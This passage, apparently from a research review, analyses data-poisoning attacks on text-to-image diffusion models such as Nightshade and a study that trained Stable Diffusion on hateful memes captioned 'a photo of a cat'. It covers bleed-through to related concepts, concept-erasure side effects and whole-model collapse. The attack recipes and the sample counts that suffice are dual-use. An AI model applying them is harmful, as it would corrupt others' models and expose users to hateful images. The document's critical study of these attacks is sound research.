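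In a later study, *DriftScope*, Laria, Han and colleagues (2026) searched for the words whose attention maps changed most after a model was trained to depict a particular dog. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 these included "bible", "dragon" and "devil", and for version 2.1 they included "dog", "woman" and "car". Similar wording can't easily explain why training on a dog would affect "bible".

The images only weakly support that ranking, though. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, pictures for the words ranked most affected and least affected both had an average similarity of 0.81 to the original model's pictures. On version 2.1, the scores were 0.81 for the most affected words and 0.84 for the least. The training clearly changed pictures for words unrelated to dogs, but on the newer model it seems to have changed them all by about the same amount. This looks more like a small shift common to every prompt than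 a special link between dogs and bibles.

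## How well does closeness between text embeddings predict the damage?

Prompts close to a poisoned concept in text-embedding space are damaged more, on average, than distant ones, as the Nightshade group's distance test showed for SDXL. The test did not show that distance can predict which particular prompts will fail, because it gave only averages for broad bands of distance and did not compare distance with any other predictor.

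### What a distance of 4.8 means

Shan and colleagues introduced the 4.8 cut-off to count the training images that concern a concept or something close to it, not to judge damage. Such images compete with the poison. The researchers based the cut-off on the L2 (straight-line) distances between synonyms in CLIP's text encoder.

Including neighbours within a distance of 4.8 raises the count much more for some words than for others. "Sculpture" appears in 0.032% of LAION-Aesthetic captions, but 0.98% concern sculpture or one of its neighbours. For "fantasy", the figure rises only from 0.040% to 0.047%.

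In a test with 15 objects, the success of the mismatched-caption attack correlated more closely with the wider count than with the frequency of the word alone. Clean pictures of a neighbouring concept therefore seem to help protect a concept, through the same carry-over between similar words that causes bleed-through.

Still, distances between synonyms can't show where damage stops, and in the distance test it continued well past 4.8.

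The number also has no meaning apart from the encoder that produced it. CLIP's embeddings are often scaled to length one before anyone compares them, and two vectors of length one can never be more than 2 apart. Distances of 4.8 or 9 therefore imply longer, unscaled vectors. If two embeddings both have length $r$ and lie a distance $D$ apart, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{D^2}{2r^2}$$

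At a distance of 4.8, the cosine similarity between two vectors is 0.54 if both have length 5, 0.88 if both have length 10 and 0.97 if both have length 20. The same cut-off could therefore include loosely related words with one encoder and only near-duplicates with another. SDXL uses two text encoders and other models use different ones, so applying the cut-off elsewhere requires measuring the distances between synonyms again. Those distances also depend on how the embeddings of a prompt's tokens are combined into one vector.

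L2 distance does have one advantage over cosine similarity. Subtracting one embedding from another removes the average component $m$ that they share:

$$(m + d) - (m + d') = d - d'$$

The distance therefore reflects only what distinguishes the two prompts, whereas cosine similarity also counts the shared part.

Its weakness is that it mixes direction with length. Two embeddings that point the same way, one of length 10 and the other of length 15, are 5 apart and so count as unrelated. Yet in the shared-matrix calculation, training on the first would shift the second strongly. The size of that shift depends on the dot product, which is related to the distance by

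$$e \cdot e' = \frac{\lVert e \rVert^2 + \lVert e' \rVert^2 - D^2}{2}$$

Ranking a concept's neighbours by distance gives the same order as ranking them by dot product if all embeddings have the same length. But if lengths vary, the longer of two equally distant neighbours receives the larger shift, which can't be predicted from distance alone.

### Similarity between pictures

The main alternative to text distance comes from *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, first posted in October 2023 by researchers at Netflix, NetApp and the German security institute CISPA. They examined whether an attacker could make a model produce hateful memes in response to harmless prompts.

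The experiments used Stable Diffusion 2 and four memes, including Pepe the Frog and an antisemitic caricature known as the Happy Merchant. For each meme, the researchers collected close variants from the message board 4chan and gave every image the caption "a photo of a cat" or, in a second series, "a photo of a dog". They then trained the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these image-caption pairs, with no clean data mixed in, going through the set 40 times.

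Twenty images were enough to make the targeted prompt produce any of the four memes, and five were enough for some. But after an attack on "cat" with 20 Happy Merchant images, the prompts for "dog", "airplane" and "truck" also produced pictures resembling that meme.

The group also generated pictures for 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compared them with the original photos using FID. The score was 40.4 for the clean model, 91.9 after the attack on "cat", and 84.7 after the same attack on "dog". Few of those captions could have been about the targeted animal, so the attack must have affected many other prompts.

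More poisoned images did more damage, with FID rising from 46.8 at five images to 160.3 at 50 in one series. But the model always made 40 passes through the data, so it also trained for ten times as many steps with 50 images as with five.

The CISPA experiment damaged "truck", while the Nightshade group found that nearly all distant concepts survived. The results probably differ because Nightshade's update included 100,000 clean pairs, which could undo any shift common to all prompts, and every training image in the CISPA experiment was poison.

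To explain why some prompts suffered more than others, the CISPA group compared pictures instead of text embeddings. They had the clean model draw 100 pictures for each of two prompts and used an image encoder called BLIP to turn every picture into an embedding. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all 10,000 cross-pairs:

$$S(p, q) = \frac{1}{100 \cdot 100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \sum_{j=1}^{100} \cos\big(f(x_i), f(y_j)\big)$$

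Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the pictures for prompts $p$ and $q$, and $f$ is the encoder. In every case tested, the higher a prompt scored against the targeted prompt, the more its pictures resembled the meme after poisoning.

That is limited evidence, because each case covered only four concepts, one of which was the target. A random ranking of the other three would be right one time in six. Repeating the test with other memes adds little independent evidence when the concepts and the model stay the same. A second check used "cartoon cat", "cartoon dog", "cartoon airplane" and "cartoon truck", with a different cartoon concept as the target. Picture similarity again gave the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

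The group did not test whether text distance would have predicted the damage as accurately. It may well have, since "dog" is presumably closer to "cat" than "truck" is by either measure.

Some of the differences in damage between prompts could also have existed before the attack. The study used BLIP again to score how closely each prompt's pictures resembled the meme, and apparently did not subtract the score of the clean model's pictures. The clean model's picture of a dog may already look more like a cartoon face than its picture of a truck does.

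BLIP's similarity scores also seem to be high even for unrelated pictures. "Truck" had the lowest similarity to "cat", but still scored 60%, which the group took as the reason the attack affected it. In one of their runs, "dog" pictures that looked like the Happy Merchant scored about 80% against the meme. When they prevented the damage to "dog" in other runs, the score fell by only about 11%. This suggests that an ordinary picture of a dog scores around 70% against a caricature of a man, so 60% between cats and trucks may be no more than BLIP gives any two unrelated pictures. The order of the scores could still be informative, but their absolute size explains little.

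### What one picture of a dog could fix

The same researchers looked for a way to hide the attack by limiting its side effects. They added one correctly captioned photo of a dog to the 20 poison images and trained the clean model on all 21. "Dog" now produced dogs, and "truck" and "airplane" also produced normal pictures, although the data contained no trucks or airplanes. FID fell from 91.9 to 49.4, which removed more than four fifths of the increase caused by the poisoning. "Cat" still produced pictures of the meme, though they resembled it slightly less. The reverse experiment, with "dog" as the target and one photo of a cat, brought FID down from 84.7 to 49.1.

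Strictly speaking, this is prevention, not repair, because the good photo was present during the attack. It still gives a clue to how the damage spreads, especially when compared with an attempt that failed. When the group replaced the dog photo with pictures of a "cartoon automobile", the prompt "dog" still produced the meme, even when they used ten pictures.

Some of the damage to "dog" must come from something more specific than what all the captions share, such as the start marker and the words "a photo of a". Otherwise, the automobile pictures should have prevented the damage too. A small calculation with invented overlaps can show how the shared value matrix could explain this.

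Suppose that every embedding has length one, that "cat" and "dog" overlap by 0.8, and that "truck" and "automobile" also overlap by 0.8. Each animal overlaps with each vehicle by 0.5. Training continues until "cat" has moved all the way to the meme, a shift of 1, while the correctly captioned word has a shift of 0. Training builds the change in the matrix from the embeddings in its captions, so any other word with embedding $x$ ends up with a shift of

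$$s(x) = \alpha\,(e_{\text{cat}} \cdot x) + \beta\,(e_{\text{good}} \cdot x)$$

Here $e_{\text{good}}$ is the embedding of the correctly captioned word, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers that satisfy both conditions. With a dog photo, the conditions are $\alpha + 0.8\beta = 1$ and $0.8\alpha + \beta = 0$, which give $\alpha = 2.78$ and $\beta = -2.22$. The shift for "truck" is then 0.5 × (2.78 − 2.22), or 0.28.

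| Training data | Shift in "cat" | Shift in "dog" | Shift in "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes captioned "cat" | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Memes plus a good picture of a dog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Memes plus a good picture of an automobile | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.13 |

If a prompt starts to produce the meme at a shift of about 0.4, the table matches the experiment's results. The dog photo brings "dog" below that threshold, and also "truck", because it corrects the part that all three words share. The automobile picture corrects that part too, but it barely corrects the part that only animals share, so "dog" still produces the meme.

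By the same calculation, the automobile pictures should also have protected "truck", but the researchers reported only "cat" and "dog" for that run. They also used cartoon pictures, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, since a drawn car shares a visual style with the memes and might correct the model less than a photo would.

Research on concept erasure has produced a similar result. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) removed "cat" from Stable Diffusion and found that pictures of other animals got worse. Most erasure methods let the user list concepts that the model should keep. In the paper's example images, listing visually similar animals such as "tiger" and "panther" improved the damaged pictures, but listing "house", "elephant" and "boat" did not. Protection seems to require quite a close neighbour, since even the elephant, another animal,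 was not enough. However, cats gradually reappeared as the list grew, much as the dog photo had weakened the attack on "cat".

### Where text distance works and where it fails

Text distance predicts the damage most reliably for different wordings of the same request. When the CISPA group changed the poisoned prompt from "a photo of a cat" to "an image of a cat" or "a picture of a cat", the generated images' similarity to the meme changed by only about one percentage point. In the Nightshade group's tests, near-synonyms of the target failed almost as often as the target itself.

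Closeness between text embeddings most clearly fails to predict the damage in Shan and colleagues' attack on "fantasy art", which also damaged "dragon", a concept with a distant embedding. It may also fail to predict the damage to artists' names, but the distances needed to check this are missing.

Erasure studies cover far more pairs of concepts than poisoning experiments do. They can only partly substitute for those experiments, because most erasure methods try to protect other concepts and an attacker does not. But many erasure methods, like poisoning, redirect one concept to another, and they change the same kinds of weights.

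*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* provides the best evidence from outside Chicago that text distance predicts damage. The researchers tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in different sizes, colours and materials. Accuracy on concepts that the methods should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%. Concepts were damaged more when their CLIP text embeddings were closer to that of the erased concept, as measured by cosine similarity.

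Yet in the same study, some changes failed to reach very similar prompts. Erasing "bird" left the model able to draw "a red bird". Erasing a category, such as "vehicle", usually left its members intact. In eight of eleven categories, the models still drew the members correctly about 80% of the time or more with every erasure method. By contrast, poisoning "dog" does affect "puppy", so the spread seems to depend on how a model learns the change as well as on how close the words are.

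Amara and colleagues sorted their test concepts by type of relation. They erased a concept, then used CLIP to check whether the model could still draw related ones. The table shows accuracy on those related concepts before and after erasure with three methods.

| Relation to the erased concept | Original model | MACE | AdvUnlearn | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks similar ("cat" and "tiger") | 85.0% | 66.4% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
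| Artist with a similar style (Van Gogh and Cézanne) | 69.0% | 49.2% | 27.4% | 22.8% |
| Belongs to the same family ("goldfish" and "guppy") | 92.1% | 66.9% | 60.1% | 36.7% |
| Often named together ("sun" and "moon") | 88.5% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 57.5% |

Erasing one artist lowered similar artists' scores by 20 to 46 percentage points. This comparison has a baseline, unlike the Nightshade group's artist test, so it makes it more plausible that poisoning artists' styles seriously damages them.

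Words that people often name together also lost 18 to 31 points, so the damage extends beyond things that look alike. This may be because the words appear together in captions, but "sun" and "moon" are probably close in text-embedding space too. The benchmark doesn't include embedding distances for its pairs, so its results can't be used to separate the two explanations.

A fourth method, UCE, reduced accuracy by only about 2 points for similar-looking concepts and 8 for artists. The distance between two words is the same whichever method a researcher uses, so it can at best rank the neighbours affected by one kind of training and can't predict how much damage another kind will do. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports a similar difference between methods. Erasing "Van Gogh" also changed pictures of "Picasso" and "church", and Gradient Ascent and STEREO interfered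 with them most.

Changes to one prompt don't always carry over to strongly associated prompts either. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) shows a model that still painted "A painting of starry night" in Van Gogh's style after a method called SPM was used to remove that style. This is only one image, but it contrasts with the attack on "fantasy art", which did carry over to Michael Whelan's name.

### What picture similarity and other measures could add

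Bui and colleagues used images to choose the neighbours in their erasure experiments. They generated 500 images of a concept with the original model and counted how often an image classifier listed other concepts among its ten best guesses. For "English springer", the classifier listed another spaniel, the Clumber, for 315 of the 500 images, and the Border collie for 39. When they erased the concept, strong damage was mostly limited to these neighbours.

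This experiment supports picture similarity as a predictor of the damage, using 25 concepts instead of four. But the groups were dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment, and text embeddings would probably separate those just as easily. The experiment therefore doesn't show that picture similarity predicts the damage better than text embeddings do.

Erasing one concept can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. L2 distance and the CISPA group's picture similarity miss this because they give a pair the same score in both directions. Counting a classifier's confusions has an advantage here because the counts can differ by direction. For example, a classifier may mistake pictures of an oboe for a bassoon more often than the other way round.

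Some damage has little to do with closeness of any kind. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, every erasure damaged "bell cote" and "oboe". In version 2.1, every erasure damaged "bell cote" and "projector", the two concepts that model already drew poorly. A concept therefore seems more fragile when the particular model has learned it less well. The clean model's accuracy on a prompt is easy to measure and could improve any prediction of the damage.

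The damage also depends on the concept that replaces the target, which a measure comparing only the target with its neighbours leaves out. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts and varied only the kind of concept that replaced them. Replacements far from the target in meaning caused the most damage, both to its neighbours and to a wider pool of concepts. Bui and colleagues similarly found that unrelated replacements did about as much harm as an empty prompt.

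The meme experiments also showed less damage to other prompts when the captions fitted the images, which left the model less to unlearn. Five images captioned "cat" raised FID by 6.4 in the series for which the researchers gave a figure. With fitting captions, such as "a photo of a cartoon frog" for Pepe, five images raised FID by at most 3.8 for any of the four memes.

Nightshade chose each destination at random from the same list of objects or styles as the target. Its distance test probably averages over attacks with near and far destinations, so some of the variation in damage between equally distant neighbours could come from the destination rather than from a fault in the text embeddings.

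### A test that could separate the predictors

A better experiment would poison perhaps 20 concepts, each in its own copy of a current model, and report the damage to each of several hundred other concepts. Every training run would include the same large set of clean images, as in a realistic update. Researchers would repeat some attacks with a second destination concept to see how much the choice of destination affects the damage.

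Every attack would also need a control. This would be a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps with ordinary, correctly captioned images in place of the poison. Harmless training can damage other concepts too, as language drift shows. The damage due to poison is the poisoned model's failure rate minus the control's:

$$\Delta_c = F_{\text{poisoned}}(c) - F_{\text{control}}(c)$$

A classifier alone would not be enough to measure failure. In Amara and colleagues' experiments, UCE barely reduced accuracy for concepts that looked like the erased one. But after UCE erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visual defects fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on related concepts. People also preferred the pictures made before erasure to those made after it. Human raters should therefore check at least a sample of the pictures for distortion.

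Before any poisoning, the researchers would record several possible predictors for each pair of concepts:

- the L2 distance between their text embeddings, and their cosine similarity after subtracting the average embedding
- the similarity between the clean model's pictures of them, and how often a classifier confuses them
- how often they occur together in training captions, and how often the neighbour appears in the poison captions
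- the clean model's accuracy on the neighbour, and the number of clean training images that show it

The choice of concepts matters as much as their number. Most pairs that are close in text also look alike, so a random sample would hardly distinguish the predictors. The test should include pairs with similar names or meanings but different appearances, and pairs that look alike but have little else in common. It should also limit the number of very distant concepts. In the Nightshade group's test, such concepts made up more than 96% of the list and nearly all stayed at the background failure rate, so their ranking would mostly reflect noise.

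A suitable score is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of damage with the actual order. If no two concepts tie, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are concept $i$'s places in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of concepts. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation. The researchers would fit any combination of predictors on some of the attacks and calculate $\rho$ on others, using neighbours that had played no part in the fitting. If picture similarity raises the correlation when added to text distance, it contains information that the text embeddings lack.

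Each failure rate also needs to be measured on enough pictures. With 100 pictures and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so many mildly damaged concepts would swap ranks by chance. With 1,000 pictures, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

Researchers could also use the controls to set a sounder cut-off than 4.8, which is based on how far apart synonyms are. The new cut-off would be the distance beyond which poisoned models fail no more often than their controls.

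## What happens when hundreds of concepts are poisoned at once?

Two attacks can succeed on the same model without interfering with each other, and a single image can show the effects of both. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model to turn "dog" into "cat" and "fantasy art" into "impressionism", using 100 of Nightshade's perturbed images for each. A prompt that mentioned both a dog and fantasy art then produced a cat in an impressionist style.

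The group reports that a model with 500 poisoned concepts produces something like random noise, even for prompts that nobody attacked. The group reasoned that attacks on different concepts should rarely compete, because few training images concern any one concept. By that reasoning, the model would draw only the 500 concepts and their neighbours wrongly. The group suspected that the damage spreads further because each attack slightly harms coarse features that many pictures share, and this harm adds up.

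### The decline of SDXL

To test this, the group chose nouns at random from the training data and attacked each with 100 perturbed images. It then used the poisoned models to generate images from 20,000 MSCOCO captions, and scored the images with CLIP and FID. For comparison, it also reported scores for AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, and for a model that outputs only random noise.

| Model | Poisoned concepts | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
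|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| Trained from scratch | 250 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| AttnGAN | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

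With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse than AttnGAN on both measures. Since even noise gets a CLIP score of 0.20, the loss is easier to judge as a fraction of the distance between the clean model and noise:

$$\text{Fraction lost} = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{poisoned}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noise}}}$$

SDXL lost 46% of that distance with 100 concepts poisoned, 69% with 250 and 92% with 500. The model trained from scratch lost 18%, 36% and 64% at the same numbers of concepts, and 82% at 1,000. It was trained on a million pairs, ten times as many as SDXL's update used, so the same number of attacks made up a much smaller part of its training data.

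The FID of 49.4 for pure noise looks too low to serve as a benchmark. *Denoising Score Distillation* (2025) reports an FID of 74 for real CIFAR-10 photos with a little noise added, and 206 with more. These figures aren't directly comparable with 49.4, because the photos are tiny and the reference set was different. But it is hard to see how pure noise could score 49.4 against MSCOCO when photos with some noise score far worse against their own collection. The steady rise in SDXL's FID still indicates damage, but the closeness of 47.4 to 49.4 is weak evidence that its pictures had turned into noise.

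### Could bleed-through alone do this?

The MSCOCO captions describe everyday scenes, so many must mention a poisoned concept or one closely related to it. A rough calculation suggests that ordinary bleed-through alone could ruin most prompts.

In the distance test on SDXL, one attack with 100 samples did damage equivalent to losing about 22 of 2,000 concepts, or 1.1%. Suppose that each new attack destroys 1.1% of whatever is still intact. After $k$ attacks, the share of concepts that still work is

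$$(1 - 0.011)^k$$

That is about a third after 100 attacks, 6% after 250 and less than 1% after 500. The real figures would differ because random nouns may have fewer neighbours than the concepts in the distance test, and attacks on similar words would damage the same neighbours twice. Still, falling average scores are roughly what many separate attacks should produce.

The kind of failure is harder to explain this way. A single attack makes the model draw a recognisable picture of the wrong thing. But the example pictures Shan and colleagues show for three prompts they did not target ("a person", "a painting" and "seashell") are noticeably worse at 250 poisoned concepts and resemble noise at 500 to 1,000.

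"Person" and "painting" are so broad that many attacks could affect them. "Seashell" is a better test because it lies far from most other concepts in text-embedding space, as the group shows in a two-dimensional plot. Flattening the embeddings can only shrink distances, so a word that looks isolated in the plot really is isolated. But the group does not give the distance from "seashell" to the nearest poisoned noun, and one or two of the 500 random nouns could be fairly close. Bleed-through from several attacks with different destinations might also leave no recognisable object in the picture.

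### A larger test with weaker attacks

In their 2024 follow-up, Ding and colleagues tested many more prompts. This experiment was more thorough, but it wasn't independent, because Shan and Zhao co-wrote the paper.

The group further trained three existing models on 50,000 image-caption pairs each. It chose the poisoned concepts at random from 500 of the most frequent nouns in LAION-Aesthetics and used 40 poison samples per concept, which it considered a very weak attack. It then prompted each model for "a photo of" 1,000 different nouns, generating five pictures per noun. Half of the nouns came from that list of 500, and the rest were other common nouns that the group never poisoned.

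Each picture had to pass two automatic tests: a CLIP score above 0.236 and a score above 6.5 on an aesthetics measure, which estimates how appealing a picture looks. The group set the CLIP threshold so that 90% of pictures from the clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 exceed it. It calls the share of pictures that pass both tests "model utility". The group combined the tests because CLIP alone let some bad pictures through. An appendix to the extended version of the study shows pictures that are wrong or have no content but still scored 0.249 and 0.261. The group did not use FID, which it considers a poor measure of visual quality.

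| Poisoned concepts | SD 1.5, mismatched captions | SD 1.5, perturbed images | SD 2.1, mismatched captions | SDXL, mismatched captions | Trained from scratch, mismatched captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 88.4% | 89.1% | 87.7% | 72.8% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 66.3% | 18.1% | 49.5% | 52.2% |
| 250 | 41.6% | 55.2% | 17.0% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| 500 | 35.6% | 47.3% | 11.6% | 38.4% | 47.8% |

Utility fell sharply in every column, but much of the fall came with the first 100 poisoned concepts. SDXL lost 38 percentage points by 100 concepts and only 11 more by 500. Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost 71 points by 100 and another 6 or 7 by 500. The group tested nothing between 1 and 100 concepts, so it is unclear whether the damage in that range builds gradually or appears suddenly.

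The model trained from scratch levelled off at a little under half. Its training set had 150,000 pairs, but the paper is inconsistent about how many were poisoned. The text gives 40 poison samples per concept, while the formula in the set-up description gives 120. The larger number is more likely, since the proportion of poison was reportedly the same as in the other runs.

Mismatched captions did more damage than perturbed images, although Nightshade's perturbed images are much stronger than ordinary mislabelled photos in attacks on a single concept. The group generated the mismatched samples here by prompting Stable Diffusion 1.5 for "a photo of" the destination concept, as Nightshade does for the images it perturbs towards. Unlike ordinary photos, they were therefore already typical and consistent pictures of the destination, with no disguise to weaken them.

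The results for SDXL are milder than the earlier ones. Shan and colleagues describe something like noise when 500 concepts are poisoned, whereas 38% of pictures in the follow-up passed both tests. The earlier attacks used 100 samples per concept instead of 40, which may explain the difference. A model that fails 62% of the time is badly damaged, but these scores don't show that it is unable to produce meaningful images. The scores may also be too generous, since some meaningless pictures pass the CLIP test. Having people rate the collapsed models' pictures, as they did in the earlier study's tests of single attacks, would help settle this.

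### Targeted and untargeted words did equally badly

Ding and colleagues found that poisoned models did almost as badly on unpoisoned nouns as on poisoned ones. Averaged over all 15 poisoned models in their table, the share of pictures that passed the CLIP test was only about 0.3 percentage points lower for the poisoned nouns. On SDXL with 500 poisoned concepts, the share was 47.2% for the poisoned nouns and 47.4% for the others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 poisoned concepts and perturbed images, the poisoned nouns did better, at 81.0% against 71.7%. These results suggest that the collapse is not only bleed-through from many attacks, which should hurt the poisoned concepts most and distant ones least.

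The CLIP test can detect a successful attack. In another experiment, the group trained five copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a single poisoned concept that made up 1% of the training data. The CLIP pass rate fell to 11.6% for the poisoned concept but stayed at 83.2% for 500 unpoisoned nouns. The model was drawing the wrong thing, but the pictures still looked good, with 92% passing the aesthetics test.

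In the runs with 100 or more concepts, the individual attacks apparently failed to do what an attacker would want. This is surprising even for 40 samples, since 50 Nightshade images were enough for a 70% to 80% success rate in the earlier study. But overall quality dropped so much that a model with hundreds of poisoned concepts was of little use for any of them.

This is better evidence of general damage than the example pictures, because it covers hundreds of words and does not show the difference that bleed-through should produce. It also makes it less likely that the collapse is just the sum of hundreds of successful attacks. Training on so many false pairs seems to harm the whole model, but the runs do not show whether the number of concepts matters or only the amount of poison, because the two rose together.

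The collapse is an obstacle for an attacker who wants to plant many working triggers in one model, and *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) looks for ways to avoid it.

The group took some care to separate the two lists of nouns, and reports that 78.4% of the 500 unpoisoned nouns have no synonym on the poisoned list. About 108 do, and others may be closely related to a poisoned noun without being synonyms. The group could check how much this matters by sorting the unpoisoned nouns by their distance to the nearest poisoned one. If the damage is general, the most distant nouns should fail about as often as the rest.

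### Poisoning rarer words

Ding and colleagues also tested whether an attacker has to target common words. They poisoned 500 nouns ranked between about 1,500 and 2,000 in frequency and tested the model on 500 unpoisoned nouns ranked 501 to 1,000. Utility on those unpoisoned nouns was 39.2%, compared with 37.5% when they poisoned the 500 most common nouns instead.

An attack on rare words therefore did almost as much harm to common ones. This is consistent with general damage to the model, although rare nouns can also be close in meaning to common ones. For example, an attack on a rare word for a boat could still affect "boat".

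The 37.5% doesn't match the main results, where only 34.0% of pictures of unpoisoned nouns passed the CLIP test after an attack on 500 common concepts. A picture must pass both that test and the aesthetics test to count towards utility, so utility for the same pictures can't be higher than 34.0%. The group may have used a different list of test words or retrained the model. Either way, results in this set-up can vary by several points, so the gap between 37.5% and 39.2% is too small to interpret.

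### What the failures look like

When Ding and colleagues poisoned only "bird", the word's attention map showed the clear outline of a chandelier. In a model with hundreds of poisoned concepts, the maps usually had no recognisable outline.

The group tracked this change for "seashell" and "balloon" in Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it raised the number of poisoned concepts from 100 to 500. Neither word was poisoned, and both were at a distance of more than 4.8 from every poisoned concept, though that is not far enough to rule out bleed-through. The maps for both words gradually broke up into scattered dots, and the pictures became incoherent.

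Poisoned and unpoisoned words failed in the same way. When the group poisoned 500 concepts, the maps looked like noise both for "apple", which it had poisoned towards "hat", and for "turtle", which it had not poisoned. This happened both in a model trained from scratch and in one the group had trained further. The apple did not turn into a hat, which again suggests that the individual attack had not worked.

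Prompts with two objects failed too. For "a photo of dog wearing hat", a working model links "dog" and "hat" to different parts of the picture. In the collapsed model, the maps of these links were noisy and closely resembled each other, so the generator could apparently no longer match each word to its own part of the picture. By contrast, the model that drew an impressionist cat for "dog" and "fantasy art" had kept its two false associations separate.

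The group inspected the maps by eye and reports that most looked like noise, but gives no count. Yet even with 500 poisoned concepts and perturbed images, 56.6% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures passed the CLIP test. Some recognisable pictures may therefore have had noisy maps, or many unrecognisable ones may have passed the test. Comparing each picture's score with its map would help show which.

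Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed differently, producing many pictures that were a single block of colour and others that were blurred and had lost their subject. With 100 poisoned concepts, 85.4% of its pictures still passed the CLIP test, but the share that passed the aesthetics test fell from 95.0% to 28.8%. About 67% of its pictures passed the CLIP test and failed on aesthetics. The group set the CLIP threshold using Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it may be too lenient for the newer model. But an ugly picture of the right object and a blank one that CLIP wrongly accepts would both pass the CLIP test and fail on aesthetics, so the scores can't show how many of each there were.

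The group suspects the autoencoder. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an encoder, which compresses images into latents, but version 2.1 has a different decoder, which its developers had tuned on high-quality images. When a damaged generator produces a latent unlike anything in that tuning data, the decoder may be unable to turn it into a picture. Because the encoder is the same, researchers could easily test this by passing version 2.1's failed latents through version 1.5's decoder. If this produced pictures instead of blocks of colour, the decoder would be at fault, and the generator would be less damaged than it appears.

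### Two smaller image collections

Ding and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 tiny images in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. In these tests, they used a classifier trained on the same classes to check whether each picture showed the right class, which is a stricter standard than a minimum CLIP score.

For CIFAR-10, the group trained each model from scratch and added 3,000 mislabelled images to the 5,000 correct ones in each poisoned class. For ImageNet, it first trained a clean model on the whole dataset, then trained it further on 50 images from each of 100 classes. It mislabelled all 50 images in each poisoned class.

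| Collection | Poisoned classes | All classes | Unpoisoned classes | Poisoned classes' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 96.4% | 96.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 65.7% | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 60.0% | 67.9% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 47.3% | 68.0% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 45.2% | 87.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 43.4% | – | 43.4% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 73.5% | 73.5% | – |
| ImageNet | 10 | 71.7% | 72.4% | 1.3% |
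| ImageNet | 50 | 53.9% | 56.7% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 17.1% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

The accuracy for all classes should equal the average of the accuracies for poisoned and unpoisoned classes, weighted by the number of classes in each group. With six poisoned classes in CIFAR-10, for example, 0.4 × 68.0 + 0.6 × 33.5 gives 47.3, which matches the printed figure. Every row adds up except the one with eight poisoned classes, where the weighted average is 50.6% but the printed figure is 45.2%. If the figure for the unpoisoned classes is wrong, it should be about 60%. That would remove the odd jump to 87.4% and leave the unpoisoned classes between 60% and 68% in every poisoned run.

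The group accepts that the CIFAR-10 model did not implode, which makes it a counterexample to general collapse. Unpoisoned classes lost a lot of accuracy when the first two classes were poisoned, but did not get worse as the group poisoned more. Even with all ten classes poisoned, the model drew the right thing 43.4% of the time. A model that learned its training data perfectly would do so 62.5% of the time, because five eighths of the images for each class had the correct label. The group's explanation is that ten one-word prompts are simple enough for the model to learn, whether the labels are true or false.

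The first row with poison is hard to explain. Poisoning two classes reduced accuracy on the other eight by 34 points, yet the poisoned classes scored higher than those eight. The researchers note that accuracy varies a lot between CIFAR-10's classes. With only two classes poisoned, the result could depend heavily on which two were chosen, and the researchers report no repeated runs with other choices.

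The ImageNet results are closer to a collapse. Poisoning ten classes barely affected accuracy on the unpoisoned ones, but poisoning 100 reduced it to 19.0%. Attention maps for the unpoisoned classes "collie" and "perfume" also deteriorated. Unlike in the LAION tests, the individual attacks succeeded completely, with accuracy on poisoned classes close to zero.

The last ImageNet row is an extreme case. With all 100 classes poisoned, every image used in the model's further training had a false label, and the 900 unpoisoned classes did not appear in that data. A developer would rarely train a model this way. ImageNet also contains many dog breeds and other groups of similar classes, so unpoisoned classes such as "collie" may have resembled several poisoned ones.

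### Repairing a collapsed model

One way to repair a poisoned model is to train it further on clean data, although a single Nightshade attack had stayed mostly intact after 200,000 clean samples. Ding and colleagues tried this repair on Stable Diffusion 1.5 after poisoning 500 concepts with perturbed images. The last column of the table is calculated from their results, with the clean model's 90.0% as the target.

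| Clean samples in the repair | Pictures that pass the CLIP test | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% | – |
| 5,000 | 66.0% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 70.2% | 41% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% | 45% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% | 50% |

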